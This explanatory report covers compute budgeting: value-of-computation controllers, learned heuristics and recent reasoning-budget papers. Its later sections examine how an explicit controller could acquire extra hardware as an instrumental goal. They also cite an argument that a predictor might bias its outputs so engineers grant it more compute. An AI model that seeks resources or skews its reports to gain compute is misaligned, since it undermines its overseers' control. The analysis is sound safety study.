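# Are learned compute-budgeting heuristics safer than controllers that calculate the value of each computation?

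## How a system decides how much to compute

Compute budgeting means deciding how much computation to use on a problem, and on which steps. Any system that can vary how long it thinks has to do this. A chess program can look three moves ahead or twelve, and a language model can write two lines of reasoning or two hundred before it answers. More thinking usually gives a better answer, but it also takes time, uses electricity or keeps the machine from working on another problem.

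Sometimes the only difficulty in deciding how much to compute is that computing takes time and power. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) describes a Mars rover that has to plan its next move as a sandstorm approaches. The longer the rover plans, the better its plan, but planning uses power, and if the rover plans for too long, the storm may reach it before it finishes.

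Classical decision theory doesn't address how much an agent should compute before acting. Its perfectly rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility at every instant. Russell and Subramanian (1995) point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because picking an action takes computation and computation takes time. A program can meet a weaker standard by eventually arriving at the choice that would have been right when it started. A chess program that meets this standard will find the right move, but it may take 10^50 times too long.

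So a real system has two problems, which Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, call the object level and the metalevel. At the object level the system chooses what to do in the world, such as which move to play or which answer to give. At the metalevel it chooses which computation to run next, or chooses to run none and act. Hay and colleagues trace the idea of treating the metalevel as a decision problem in its own right to 1968, when J. E. Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good proposed it independently. Good wanted to use it to control search in chess.

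### The value of a computation

The standard theory comes from Russell and Wefald's 1991 paper. *Principles of Metareasoning* treats the choice to perform a computation like any other decision, weighing its expected benefit against the time and resources it uses. Because a computation has no other effect on the outside world, it can only be beneficial through the action the system later takes.

To write this down, let b be the system's current state of belief about the problem. Let Stop(b) be the score it can expect if it answers now. Let Best(b) be the score it can expect if it goes on in the best possible way from b, with the costs of any later computations already deducted (the best way to go on may of course be to stop). The value of computation, or VOC, of a computation c is then

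VOC(c, b) = E[Best(b′)] − Stop(b) − cost(c)

where b′ is the state of belief after c has run. The system does not know beforehand what c will turn up, so b′ is random, and E takes the average over the possibilities. The policy that follows is short. As *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) puts it in symbols, stopping has a VOC of zero, and the system runs whichever computation has the highest VOC until none is positive. Then it acts on what it believes.

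Here is an example that will recur. A system is working on a question, and scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As things stand it has a 0.70 chance of being correct. One more pass over the problem would raise that to 0.76, and a pass costs 0.02. The VOC of the pass is 0.76 − 0.70 − 0.02 = +0.04, so the system continues. The next pass would bring the chance to 0.77 at the same cost. Its VOC is 0.77 − 0.76 − 0.02 = −0.01, so the system stops and answers. It ends with an expected score of 0.74 after costs, against 0.70 for answering at once and 0.73 for running both passes. (This assumes that no later pass would do much better, an assumption that turns out to matter.)

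The 0.76 is an average over what the pass might turn up. A pass that only confirms the answer the system would have given anyway adds nothing to the score; all of the gain comes from the cases where the pass changes the answer. Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the corresponding formula for a game-playing program. Let α be the estimated value of the best move found so far, and let p(x) be the probability density that a further look at some rival move leaves that rival with the value x. The expected benefit of looking, before costs, is

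∫ (x − α) p(x) dx, taken over all x greater than α.

Only values above α count, because only they would make the program switch moves. If the best move is worth 10 points and the rival 8, a search that will leave the rival at either 12 or 4 with equal odds is worth half of 2, or 1 point. A search that will leave the rival at either 9 or 7 is worth nothing, however much more accurate the estimate becomes.

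### Why nobody computes it exactly

Best(b′) is the hard part to calculate. To find the value of a belief state under the best continuation, the system must work out which computation it would run next, which it would run after each possible result, and so on to the end of every branch.

Lin and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of planning problems, solving the metalevel problem takes at most polynomially longer than solving the original problem with the same planner, but they explain that this result has no practical use. Their construction runs the planner to completion and records every state it passes through. By then the system has its plan and no longer needs to decide whether planning is worthwhile. The proof also assumes advance knowledge of how the planner will behave on the problem, which the system generally lacks. Working out the budget also takes time, so the system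 needs a budget for that work, then a budget for setting that budget, and Lin and colleagues note that this regress has no end.

*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) records that Russell and Wefald, the founders of the theory, described optimal metareasoning as intractable.

Small problems can be an exception. Hay and colleagues study a choice between an option with a known success rate and one with an unknown rate that the system can simulate, with a penalty of c per run. They prove that the best policy never needs more than roughly 1/(4c) simulations (about ten, at the penalty of 0.02 used above), and that a computer can find this policy in time proportional to 1/c². They also show that, in general, the expected number of computations under the best policy cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the penalty per computation. In the running example, perfect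 information is worth at most 0.30, so with a penalty of 0.02 per pass the best policy runs no more than 15 passes on average. This bound does not provide a method for finding the best policy in a problem of realistic size.

### The one-step approximation

What people do in practice is to pretend that the next computation will be the last. This is the myopic, or one-step, value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) writes out the formula, which in the notation used here is

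VOC₁(c, b) = E[Stop(b′)] − Stop(b) − cost(c)

The only change is that Stop(b′) replaces Best(b′). The system no longer has to evaluate the branching possibilities beyond the next step, and needs only to forecast how good its answer will be after that step. The running example used this kind of arithmetic.

The one-step estimate, VOC₁, can be lower than the true VOC but never higher, because stopping is always an option after a computation and so Best(b′) is never lower than Stop(b′). Hay and colleagues prove that whenever a system using the one-step estimate would compute again, the best policy would too. But such a system can stop when the best policy would continue. Suppose a third pass in the running example would raise the chance of a correct answer from 0.77 to 0.85. Starting from 0.76, two more passes would then raise it by 0.09 at a cost of 0.04, so the true VOC of the second pass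 is at least +0.05. The one-step estimate is still −0.01, so the system stops too early.

The one-step policy is optimal when each computation brings less improvement than the one before, but many problems don't meet this condition. *Learning to select computations* uses the running example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate ahead of a tornado, based on slow and noisy simulations. A single reassuring simulation may not be enough to call off an evacuation, so it has no value by itself, even though two or more might be enough.

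Even so, the approximation has worked well. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that the one-step assumption is untenable in general but used it anyway in a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat a standard alpha-beta search that used the same evaluation function and expanded significantly more positions. Russell later refined the program to consider each successor position individually. Against an alpha-beta search six moves deep, the refined program won six games and lost two, examining 76,371 positions to its opponent's 4,640,323. Russell calls the results preliminary, and eight games are too few to judge playing strength with much confidence, but a roughly sixtyfold reduction in positions examined is unlikely to be luck.

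### A rule that makes the same choices

A system can also use a rule that doesn't calculate the value of another pass. Uncertainty here means the probability that the system's current answer is wrong, which in the running example is 0.30 at the start and 0.24 after one pass. Under the rule "continue while uncertainty exceeds 0.25", the system runs the first pass because 0.30 is above the threshold, and stops before the second because 0.24 is below it.

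Those are the same choices that the VOC calculation made, but the rule doesn't contain the forecasts of 0.76 and 0.77 or the penalty of 0.02. It compares two numbers, neither of which is the value of a computation. A rule like this is a budgeting heuristic, which goes directly from the current state to "continue" or "stop".

The 0.25 threshold works because a person or a training process found that, on problems of this sort, further passes stop being worthwhile at about that level of uncertainty. Such a decision is *amortized*, meaning that training has worked it out and stored it in a rule so that the system need not work it out again on each use. The rule reflects the conditions under which it was trained. If the penalty for a pass rises to 0.07, the first pass has a VOC of −0.01. A controller that recalculates VOC with the new penalty stops at once, whereas the threshold rule runs the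 pass as before.

A simple rule can match the full calculation on every input, as an example from Hay and colleagues shows. A system must choose between option A, which succeeds half the time, and option B, which is equally likely to be a good version that succeeds two thirds of the time or a bad version that succeeds one third of the time. It can simulate B as often as it likes, but each simulation subtracts a fixed amount from its payoff. After s successes and f failures, the odds that B is the good version are 2^(s − f) to 1, so the best policy depends only on the difference between the two tallies, whatever the size of the deduction. If the deduction is 0.005, for instance, the best policy is to keep simulating until successes and failures differ by two, then choose B if successes are ahead and A if failures are. A system can follow this rule with just a counter, and it will always act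 as it would if it calculated the full VOC each time.

The one-step approximation does worse than the counting rule in the same example. After one simulation the tallies differ by one, and a single further simulation cannot improve the choice, because it either widens the gap, which confirms the current favorite, or closes it, which leaves A and B tied. The one-step value of continuing is therefore zero minus the penalty for running a simulation, so a controller that relies on it stops there. Over many such problems, this controller scores about 0.523 after penalties, while the counting rule scores 0.532. The difference is small, but it shows that a rule that doesn't calculate the value of computation can beat a controller that does when the controller has to approximate, as it always must outside toy problems.

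Russell and Subramanian argue for optimizing the whole program, given the machine it runs on and the environment it faces, because an agent that tries to find the best sequence of computations for each decision may use more computation on the search than the decision justifies. They call the best program for a given machine and environment bounded-optimal. The definition doesn't require such a program to reason about the value of its own computations.

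A system can also amortize only part of its metareasoning. According to Furcy's (1999) summary, Russell and Wefald's 1991 book *Do the Right Thing* emphasizes compilation, which lets an agent make the same decisions faster. In their game-playing work, they had already compiled parts of the metareasoning ahead of time, so the program could estimate the effect of each search step with little computation. But it still picked the step with the highest estimate, so for this report's question it belongs with the controllers that calculate the value of each computation.

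### What an explicit controller contains

An explicit controller is a budgeting component that estimates the value of computation (VOC) of its options while it runs and picks the one with the highest estimate.

A controller that calculates the value of each computation needs a utility, a single scale for weighing better answers against computing time. In the running example, the scale is the chance of a correct answer, minus 0.02 for each pass. The controller also needs a model of what its computations will yield, since the figures 0.76 and 0.77 are forecasts it must have before it runs either pass. Russell's Othello program based its forecasts on statistics gathered from earlier positions. The controller also needs a set of computations to choose from. In the example, it can either run another pass or stop, but a larger system might also be able to call a search engine or request more machines.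 Finally, the controller needs to compare the estimates and choose the option with the highest one.

Researchers usually formalize most of this as a metalevel Markov decision process. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) defines it by a set of beliefs, a set of computations (the menu), a transition function (the model) that gives the probability of moving from one belief to another when a computation runs, and a reward function (the utility) that penalizes computations and rewards the final choice according to its expected utility.

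A researcher can write down a metalevel decision process for any budgeting problem and use it to score any budgeting rule, including the threshold rule and the counter, but this does not mean that the rule itself carries out that process. The threshold rule has a minimal menu, continue or stop, and it reads a belief, its uncertainty. It has no utility function and no model of what a pass will yield, and it never compares the values of its options. A researcher who describes the rule as "trading accuracy against cost" is describing the training that produced it or the problem it solves.

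Russell and Subramanian distinguish an agent function, which maps everything an agent has perceived to what it does, from an agent program, which implements that mapping. Quite different programs can implement the same function. In the running example, the explicit controller and the budgeting heuristic are different programs whose functions agree on both choices. People attribute some dangers of AI systems, such as a tendency to acquire resources, to components that maximize a utility while running, and an explicit controller is such a component. Leaving out the comparison may not remove any of the danger if a trained rule makes the same choices, or very nearly the same. That depends on whether the danger comes from having a utility, a model and a comparison at work inside the system, or from the choices themselves, which the rule has been trained to reproduce.

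## Learned budgeting heuristics and designs in between

A designer can train a budgeting rule without ever calculating the value of a computation. Take the threshold rule from the running example, "continue while uncertainty exceeds t", and suppose nobody yet knows what t should be. The designer tries several values on the problem and scores each one: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.02 for every pass. With t at 0.35 the system answers at once and averages 0.70. With t at 0.25 it runs one pass and averages 0.74, and with t at 0.235 it runs two and averages 0.73. The designer keeps 0.25. (Any value from 0.24 to just under 0.30 would do equally well here; a large and varied set of problems narrows it down.)

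The score included the value of a correct answer and a penalty for each pass, so both helped determine which rule was selected, though neither is part of the rule itself. Training also doesn't require forecasts of what a pass will achieve, because it can run the pass many times and average the results.

Training a neural network to budget compute works on the same principle, but with millions or billions of adjustable numbers instead of t. The network makes a choice, a formula called the reward scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring choices more likely.

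### Putting the value of computation into the reward

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, built a reward directly on the VOC. They wanted language models to write a chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning before the answer, only when it helps. For a question x with correct answer y, a chain z earns

R = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ · l(z)

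π(y | z, x) is the probability that the model gives the correct answer after writing the chain, and π(y | x) is the probability that it does so without one. l(z) is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the chain. De Sabbata and colleagues set γ, the weight of the length penalty, to 0.1.

Suppose the model has a 0.20 chance of being right without reasoning. A chain of 100 tokens raises the chance to 0.80, and another of 110 tokens raises it to 0.90. With natural logarithms, the gains are 1.39 and 1.50, the length penalties are 10 and 11, and the rewards are −8.61 and −9.50. The shorter chain has the higher reward, but both rewards are negative, so a controller that used them as VOCs would write neither chain. Training doesn't treat a negative reward as a reason to skip reasoning, because it ranks each chain only against other chains for the same question.

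The training method is a form of expert iteration, in which a model learns from the best of its own attempts. The model writes four chains for each question. The training program scores them and discards every chain that scores below the average for that question. It then fine-tunes the original model to imitate the remaining chains, and the resulting model writes the next batch. De Sabbata and colleagues ran five rounds.

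The reward contains y, the correct answer. During training y is on file, but a deployed model doesn't have it, since finding y is the reason for asking. So the deployed model can't calculate this reward. It writes one token after another, and its reasoning ends when it produces the start of an answer instead of another line of thought. (It might still have learned some internal estimate that plays a similar part, which is a question for experiments on trained networks.)

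The 3-billion-parameter Llama model that De Sabbata and colleagues trained this way wrote an average of 171 tokens of reasoning per test question, across science, common sense, mathematics and logic. The same model averaged 223 tokens after training with STaR, a similar method that rewards correct answers and ignores length, and 262 when it had only worked examples in its prompt. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 146, 215 and 254 tokens under the same three conditions. Their method therefore used 23% fewer tokens than STaR and 35% fewer than prompting on the smaller model, and 32% and 42% fewer on the larger one. (The abstract gives 23–45% across three models, which doesn't match the results for the two models that were trained.) Accuracy was slightly higher than with STaR on both models, though the margins of error overlap.

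It is harder to tell whether the models learned to budget or just to write less. De Sabbata and colleagues counted a question as easy if the untrained model could answer it without reasoning. After training with the token price, the smaller model's chains were 50% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% after STaR. For the larger model, the difference was 36% with both methods, so the token price shortened chains on easy and hard questions by the same proportion and did not make the model better at judging which questions needed more thought.

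### Choosing straight from the state

A budgeting heuristic can also be a separate component. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to regulate a reasoning model whose own parameters stay frozen. Each time the reasoning model finishes a paragraph, the controller reads the problem and all the reasoning so far, then either lets the model continue or tells it to be more concise, skip to the steps it needs, or stop and answer. Each instruction is just a short piece of text added to what the reasoning model reads next.

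The controller learns from whole attempts at a problem. A wrong answer earns a fixed penalty, however long it is. A correct answer earns a fixed reward plus a bonus proportional to

e = (L_max − L) / (L_max − L_min)

where L is the number of tokens the reasoning model wrote, and L_max and L_min are the longest and shortest correct attempts at the same problem. If three correct attempts took 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens, their values of e are 1, 0.75 and 0. Brevity earns nothing for a wrong answer, which keeps the controller from learning to cut every attempt short.

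Wen and colleagues describe their aim in terms of metareasoning, but their controller doesn't estimate the benefit or cost of a further step. On a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, it raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks by 4.7 points and cut the length of the generated text by 53.3%. It also shortened the text from models it hadn't trained with, though accuracy didn't always improve. On a 14-billion-parameter model from a different family, it cut length by 50.3% and raised accuracy by 2.9 points. On a 32-billion-parameter model, over four mathematics and science benchmarks, it cut length by 45.6% and left accuracy roughly unchanged (62.1%, against 62.3% without the controller).

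Other recent designs have the reasoning model itself decide how much to compute. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to use the first token of its response to choose whether to answer as fast as possible, reason briefly, or reason at length. After training on mathematics problems, the model was more accurate in the two shorter modes than in the long one, which suggests that it sends easy problems to the shorter modes rather than choosing at random. *When2Think* (2026) trains a model to decide both whether to reason and how much, again with an efficiency bonus that only correct answers receive. After training, its 7-billion-parameter version reasons less on a standard set of mathematics problems but more on two sets of competition problems, so rewarding efficiency doesn't always make answers shorter.

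### Predicting the gain and then allocating

*Learning How Hard to Think* (Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that still makes a forecast while it runs. The system receives many questions at once and has a fixed total of samples to distribute among them. It can sample several answers to a question and keep the best.

To build the forecast, they had a language model answer each training question many times (128 times for mathematics, 100 for programming) and recorded how often it succeeded. They then trained a predictor to estimate that success rate from the question alone. If λ is the chance that one sample succeeds, the chance that at least one of b samples succeeds is 1 − (1 − λ)^b, and one more sample raises that chance by λ(1 − λ)^b.

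For a question with λ = 0.5, successive samples add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 to the chance of success. For a harder question with λ = 0.1, they add 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. With five samples to give out, the best plan is to take the five largest gains, giving three samples to the easier question and two to the harder one. With ten samples, the easier question gets four and the harder one six. Damani and colleagues saw the same shift in their experiments, where small budgets went mostly to easy and medium questions and most of a large budget went to hard ones.

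Nobody sets a minimum gain for a sample in this scheme, but the limit on the total implies one. With a limit of five samples, the last one allocated adds 0.09 and the best one left out would add 0.081, so a controller that required each sample to add at least some amount between those two figures would choose the same allocation.

Damani and colleagues tested two ways of using the predictor. The online version works as in the example, comparing predicted gains across all the waiting questions while it runs. The offline version makes the comparison beforehand. It sorts a set of practice questions into bins by predicted gain, then works out and stores the best budget for each bin. When a new question arrives, the system still predicts the gain, but it then looks up the budget for the matching bin instead of weighing one use of computation against another.

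The savings varied with the domain:

- In mathematics, both versions matched the success rate of uniform sampling with 25–50% less computation when the average budget was eight samples or more. Below that they gained little.
- In programming, both did much better than uniform sampling at small budgets. At large budgets the offline version stayed ahead, but the online version fell behind uniform sampling.
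- In ordinary chat the saving was 0–10%. It rose to 25–40% on a selection of questions for which extra samples mattered either very much or hardly at all.
- In a routing test, where the choice was between a cheap way of generating an answer and an expensive one, the system made 25–40% fewer calls to the expensive one at similar quality.

The online version has trouble with programming because of how it compares expected gains. Half of the programming problems had a true success rate of zero. Suppose the predictor puts one of these at 1%. After 50 failed samples, the formula still gives an expected gain of about 0.006 from the next one. For a problem with a real 30% success rate, the expected gain is lower than that after only 12 samples, because by then the system has almost certainly solved it. So the online version moves samples from solvable problems to impossible ones. The offline version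 avoids this by putting impossible and nearly impossible problems in the same bin, with a shared budget based on how such problems actually turned out. In mathematics, only 5% of problems were impossible, and the two versions performed almost identically.

A system can also learn how much compute to give each question. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a learned allocation policy beat a fixed number of samples by 5.2 to 6.4 percentage points on mathematics problems, with an average limit of three samples per question. A simpler heuristic gained 0.3 to 1.2 points.

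### Learning only the hard part of the calculation

Bayesian metalevel policy search, the method that *Learning to select computations* introduced, keeps the whole comparison in the running system and trains only the part that is too expensive to calculate, the value of whatever might follow the next computation. The one-step estimate, which leaves that out, is too low. The value of perfect information, meaning the gain from learning everything relevant at no cost, is too high. The true gain lies somewhere between them, so the method learns where:

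VOC ≈ w₁ · VOI₁ + w₂ · VPI + w₃ · VPI_sub − w₄ · cost

VOI₁ is the expected gain from one more computation before subtracting its cost, VPI is the value of perfect information, and VPI_sub is the value of perfect information about only the things the computation bears on. The first three weights are each between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The fourth, w₄, is at least 1 to allow for the cost of later computations.

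In the variant of the running example with a valuable third pass, the one-step controller stopped too early, at 0.76, because one more pass would gain 0.01 at a cost of 0.02. Perfect information at that point is worth 0.24. If the learned weights are 0.9 for the one-step gain, 0.1 for perfect information and 1 for the cost, the estimated value of another pass is 0.009 + 0.024 − 0.02 = +0.013, so the learned controller continues.

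Training tries different sets of weights on simulated problems and keeps the set with the best average score after a deduction for computation. This is quick because there are only a few weights to find. The method reached 99.1% of the best possible score (0.6535 against 0.6596) in a problem about which of several options to examine, and 98.4% in a planning problem. On the first problem, the one-step controller scored 0.60, and a deep Q-network scored 0.58 after more than 200,000 practice runs. A deep Q-network is a neural network that learns from experience to estimate the value of each available action, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

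The calculation is also fast enough to be worth making. In the tornado scenario, choosing which city to simulate next took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while each simulation took at least 15 minutes.

The weights depend partly on the penalty for each computation. In a problem about when to stop deliberating, the combination that best matched the true VOC gave most of its weight to the value of perfect information when the penalty was very low, and all of it to the one-step gain when the penalty was high. If the penalty changes after training, this controller updates its penalty term at once but keeps using weights suited to the old penalty.

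### From no comparison to a full one

These designs differ in how much of the calculation is left to do when the system runs. *DeepJEPA* (2026) describes another such design for world models, which are networks that predict what will happen after an action. The network can revise each prediction up to four times. A small trained component predicts how much another revision would help, and the revisions continue while the predicted benefit exceeds a fixed threshold.

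| Design | Estimates while running | Compares while running |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | No separate estimate | Nothing; a network outputs the action |
| De Sabbata and colleagues | No separate estimate | Nothing beyond the choice of the next token |
| Damani and colleagues, offline | Gain from sampling on this question | The estimate with the edges of stored bins |
| *DeepJEPA* | Gain from one more revision | The estimate with a fixed threshold |
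| Damani and colleagues, online | Gain from each further sample on each question | All the estimates in the batch |
| *Learning to select computations* | VOC of every available computation | All the estimates, and stopping |

The middle of the table shows that an explicit controller can be simple. "Continue while the predicted gain exceeds 0.02" and "continue while uncertainty exceeds 0.25" each compare one number with one constant. But if the compute penalty for a revision is 0.02, a predicted gain above 0.02 means a positive VOC, so only the first rule makes the VOC comparison. This difference in what the numbers represent matters in practice. If the penalty doubles, a designer can double the threshold on predicted gain, but would have to go back to the data to find the new threshold on uncertainty.

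A system can be trained on predicted gains without being an explicit controller, as the offline version in the table shows. *PORA* (2026) trains a predictor of how each of two computing allowances would change the rest of an agent's run. An agent could compare the two predictions at every step and take the better allowance. Another agent could be trained to imitate those choices, and it might behave similarly without making the comparison.

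Commercial models are harder to place in the table. De Sabbata and colleagues cite Claude 3.7, which Anthropic released in 2025, as a model that lets the user control how long it reasons. The user weighs accuracy against reasoning time and sets a limit, and the model works within it. We can't tell from this setting what makes the model stop before it reaches the limit, and a model in any row of the table could have such a setting.

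### A controller that deliberates in words

The Meta-Reasoning Agent makes its budgeting decisions in written language. Researchers at Meta (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) published it on September 30, 2026, in *Thinking Before Thinking*. They built it around existing commercial models (GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) without training them further. One set of model calls, the workers, does the task, and another, the controller, decides what the workers should do next.

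The controller works in cycles of four stages. In the first, Assess, it reads what the workers have returned and updates a short summary. For a mathematical proof, the summary might note that the main argument looks sound but one lemma has no proof. In Propose, the controller lists possible next steps, such as proving the lemma, checking the argument or starting afresh. Evaluate, the only stage given the amount of budget the run has used, weighs these proposals. In Dispatch, the controller writes the workers' instructions and selects which earlier results they will receive. Each cycle uses at least four model calls before any worker starts, and these count against the same budget as the work.

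The main comparison was with a Direct Control Agent, which has the same workers but picks each action in a single call using the full history. On ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which the agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read, the Meta-Reasoning Agent with GPT-5.5 passed 71.5% of the tests, compared with 63.7% for direct control and 58.0% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The gap was smaller with Opus 4.8, where the Meta-Reasoning Agent passed 67.2%, direct control 65.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Code 65.5%. Across four benchmarks and three models, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored higher in all twelve comparisons, with an average lead of 3.6 to 4.2 points depending on the benchmark.

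These results don't isolate the benefit of weighing options, because the two agents also differ in how they use memory and summarize progress, as Dahal and colleagues acknowledge, and they didn't do equal amounts of work. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, direct control stopped after about 18% of its 1,200 calls, while the Meta-Reasoning Agent used nearly all of its allowance with every model. The extra work doesn't explain the whole difference, since direct control with Opus 4.8 doubled its calls as its allowance grew and gained less than three points. But deliberation also uses compute, and its benefits don't always make up for that. With only 400 calls, the Meta-Reasoning Agent with Opus 4.8 scored 56.6%, well below direct control's 62.7%.

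By the definition used here, this is an explicit controller, because it estimates the value of each option and acts on those estimates. In Evaluate, the model is instructed to assess each option's expected gain, its cost, and whether the gain justifies the cost given the remaining budget. The model then rates the options as high, medium or low in value and recommends some of them, and Dispatch carries out the recommendation. Dahal and colleagues call this a qualitative assessment, not an exact optimization, so the estimates are rough.

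The controller differs from the VOC policy in how it decides when to stop. The ProgramBench instructions tell it to continue, as long as budget remains, if one more worker would add anything at all. The computation an option requires therefore affects which option the controller picks, but has almost no effect on whether it continues. The designers chose this rule, and a controller with the same four stages and a meaningful penalty for each call would stop sooner.

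The trained network writes the ratings in a single pass, much as the controller that Wen and colleagues trained outputs "stop". A reader can see that the model rated one option above another, but it is no clearer than with a model that just stops whether it made anything like a forecast of the gains and the computation required. The system's written record therefore shows an explicit comparison between ratings that are themselves amortized judgments.

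This controller also has a wider range of actions to consider than any other in this section. The others choose from a list their designers fixed in advance, such as drawing one more sample, running one more simulation or stopping. Propose writes its own list each cycle, and its instructions describe the suggested actions as "starting points, not a fixed menu". The controller can act on these ideas only by reading and writing notes, launching workers or submitting an answer, but it can ask a worker to do anything, and on ProgramBench the workers can run commands and change files.

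## The argument that an explicit controller is dangerous

A controller that writes its own list of options, like the one Dahal and colleagues built, could put "rent more machines" on the list. The argument against explicit controllers starts from that possibility. It has four premises:

1. An explicit controller ranks its options by a utility.
2. Given a wider menu or a richer model of the world, it will favor options such as more hardware or a longer run.
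3. Those choices can conflict with what people want.
4. A budgeting heuristic doesn't make the comparison, so it doesn't have the tendency.

Someone could accept everything this list claims about explicit controllers and still doubt that a heuristic is any safer.

### What the utility covers

An explicit controller by definition ranks its options by a utility, but how much danger this implies depends on what the utility covers. In the running example, the utility covers a single question. It has no term for owning machines, staying switched on, or answering the next question.

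Ranking options is also different from acting on the ranking. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen quotes Holden Karnofsky's example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. Karnofsky calls such software a tool, and he calls software that also carries out the highest-scoring action an agent. By this definition an explicit controller is an agent, since it runs whichever computation scores highest. But a designer can let the controller run another pass without approval and have it only display requests for hardware, with the estimated gain and cost, for a person to approve.

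Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that people might safely operate an agent whose capabilities are limited to one task, and that restricting its actions to that task lowers the risk further. A controller that forecasts only success rates and can only continue or stop is about as narrow as an agent can be. The argument against explicit controllers therefore depends on what happens when the controller gets more options or a better model of their effects.

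### A wider menu

After its first pass, the system in the running example has a 0.76 chance of being correct. Another pass has a VOC of −0.01, so it stops. If it could also request extra machines, which would raise the chance to 0.95 at a cost of 0.10, the VOC of the request would be 0.95 − 0.76 − 0.10 = +0.09, so the controller would make it. Although nobody gave the controller a goal of acquiring hardware, doing so becomes an instrumental goal, meaning that it scores well only because it leads to a better answer.

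Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested an extreme version of this, in which a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers for the job. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made the general argument. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites it when discussing the worry that any sufficiently capable system with a persistent goal will tend to develop subgoals such as self-preservation and resource acquisition. The content of the goal hardly matters, because more resources and running time help with almost anything.

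In the running example, though, this tendency is limited. The controller turns the machines down if acquiring them would subtract more than 0.19 from its utility. No option can be worth more than 0.24 to it at that point, since the chance of a correct answer can't rise above 1. In Minsky's program, the answer is worth far more. If a correct answer were worth 1,000 instead of 1, and each pass still subtracted 0.02, the bound from Hay and colleagues on the average number of passes would rise from 15 to 15,000. So having a utility doesn't lead to unlimited acquisition unless the controller values an answer far more than the computation it requires.

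How much a controller would give up for extra machines also depends on how many future questions its utility counts. Suppose the machines stay available after the first question and would raise the score on each of the next 1,000 questions by the same 0.19. A controller that counts only the current question would still give up at most 0.19 in score to get them, while one that adds up its score over all 1,000 would give up as much as 190.

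The one-step approximation, which made controllers stop too soon in earlier examples, offers some protection here. Suppose that getting and using the machines takes two steps. The first is a request that costs 0.02 and improves nothing by itself. The second is a run on the new machines that costs 0.08 and raises the chance to 0.95. A controller that uses the one-step estimate gives the request a value of −0.02 and stops. A controller that calculates the full VOC gets +0.09 and sends the request. A better approximation of the VOC therefore makes the controller more likely to acquire resources for later use. Methods that correct the one-step estimate, such as the learned weights in *Learning to select computations*, remove some of this protection.

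A designer can't tell what a controller is able to obtain just by counting the actions on its menu, because a richer world model can have the same effect as a longer menu. A controller whose only action is to write text seems to have a short menu, but if it can forecast how an engineer will react to a message, it can in effect ask for machines. In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argues that even a system that only makes predictions would have an incentive to bias them so that engineers gave it more compute, if training minimized the errors it would make after deployment.

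### The highest estimate is usually too high

A longer menu also increases how much the controller overrates its choice, regardless of the hardware or world model. The controller picks the option with the highest estimated value, and that estimate is likely to be too high. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten options are equally good, and the error in each estimate is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. On average, the highest estimate is 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so the controller overrates its choice by about 0.03. The gap is about 0.01 with two options and 0.05 with a hundred.

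These errors are large compared with the compute penalty for a pass. Suppose every option has a true VOC of −0.01, so the controller should stop. With one option, the estimate is positive 31% of the time, and the controller wrongly continues. With ten, at least one estimate is positive more than 97% of the time.

Unfamiliar options make this worse, because their estimates tend to be less reliable. Suppose nine of the ten equally good options have errors of 0.02, and the tenth, a request for hardware that the system has never used, has an error of 0.10. The controller will choose the unfamiliar option almost 40% of the time instead of 10%, and will overrate it by about 0.10 when it does. So a controller can favor extra hardware even when it is no better than the alternatives, just because the estimate of its value is less reliable.

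Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem with learned world models. A model trained in the usual way can be overconfident, and a search for the best plan then finds "false treasures" that exist only in the model. They propose averaging over all the plausible explanations of the data instead of relying on one. A budgeting controller can more simply adjust each estimate toward the typical value for options of that kind, with the largest adjustments to the least reliable estimates. This requires an accurate measure of each estimate's reliability, which the controller often won't have for a new kind of option.

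A heuristic avoids some of the optimizer's curse, which is the tendency to overrate whichever option gets the highest noisy score. A designer who picks the best of ten thresholds on practice problems will still overrate the winner. With errors of 0.02 in each score, the winner looks about 0.03 too good. But the designer chooses only once and can check the choice, and using 100 times as many practice problems shrinks both the errors and the overestimate tenfold. An explicit controller chooses again at every step, usually without a second set of data to check against. The optimizer's curse is therefore a real reason to prefer a heuristic when there are many options and the estimates are poor, but it doesn't show whether the heuristic will take more resources than people want.

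### When the choice conflicts with what people want

Most requests for more computing power don't conflict with what people want. Cloud services, for example, add servers when demand rises, and their customers are glad to pay for them. A conflict can arise when the controller's evaluation of an option leaves out something people care about.

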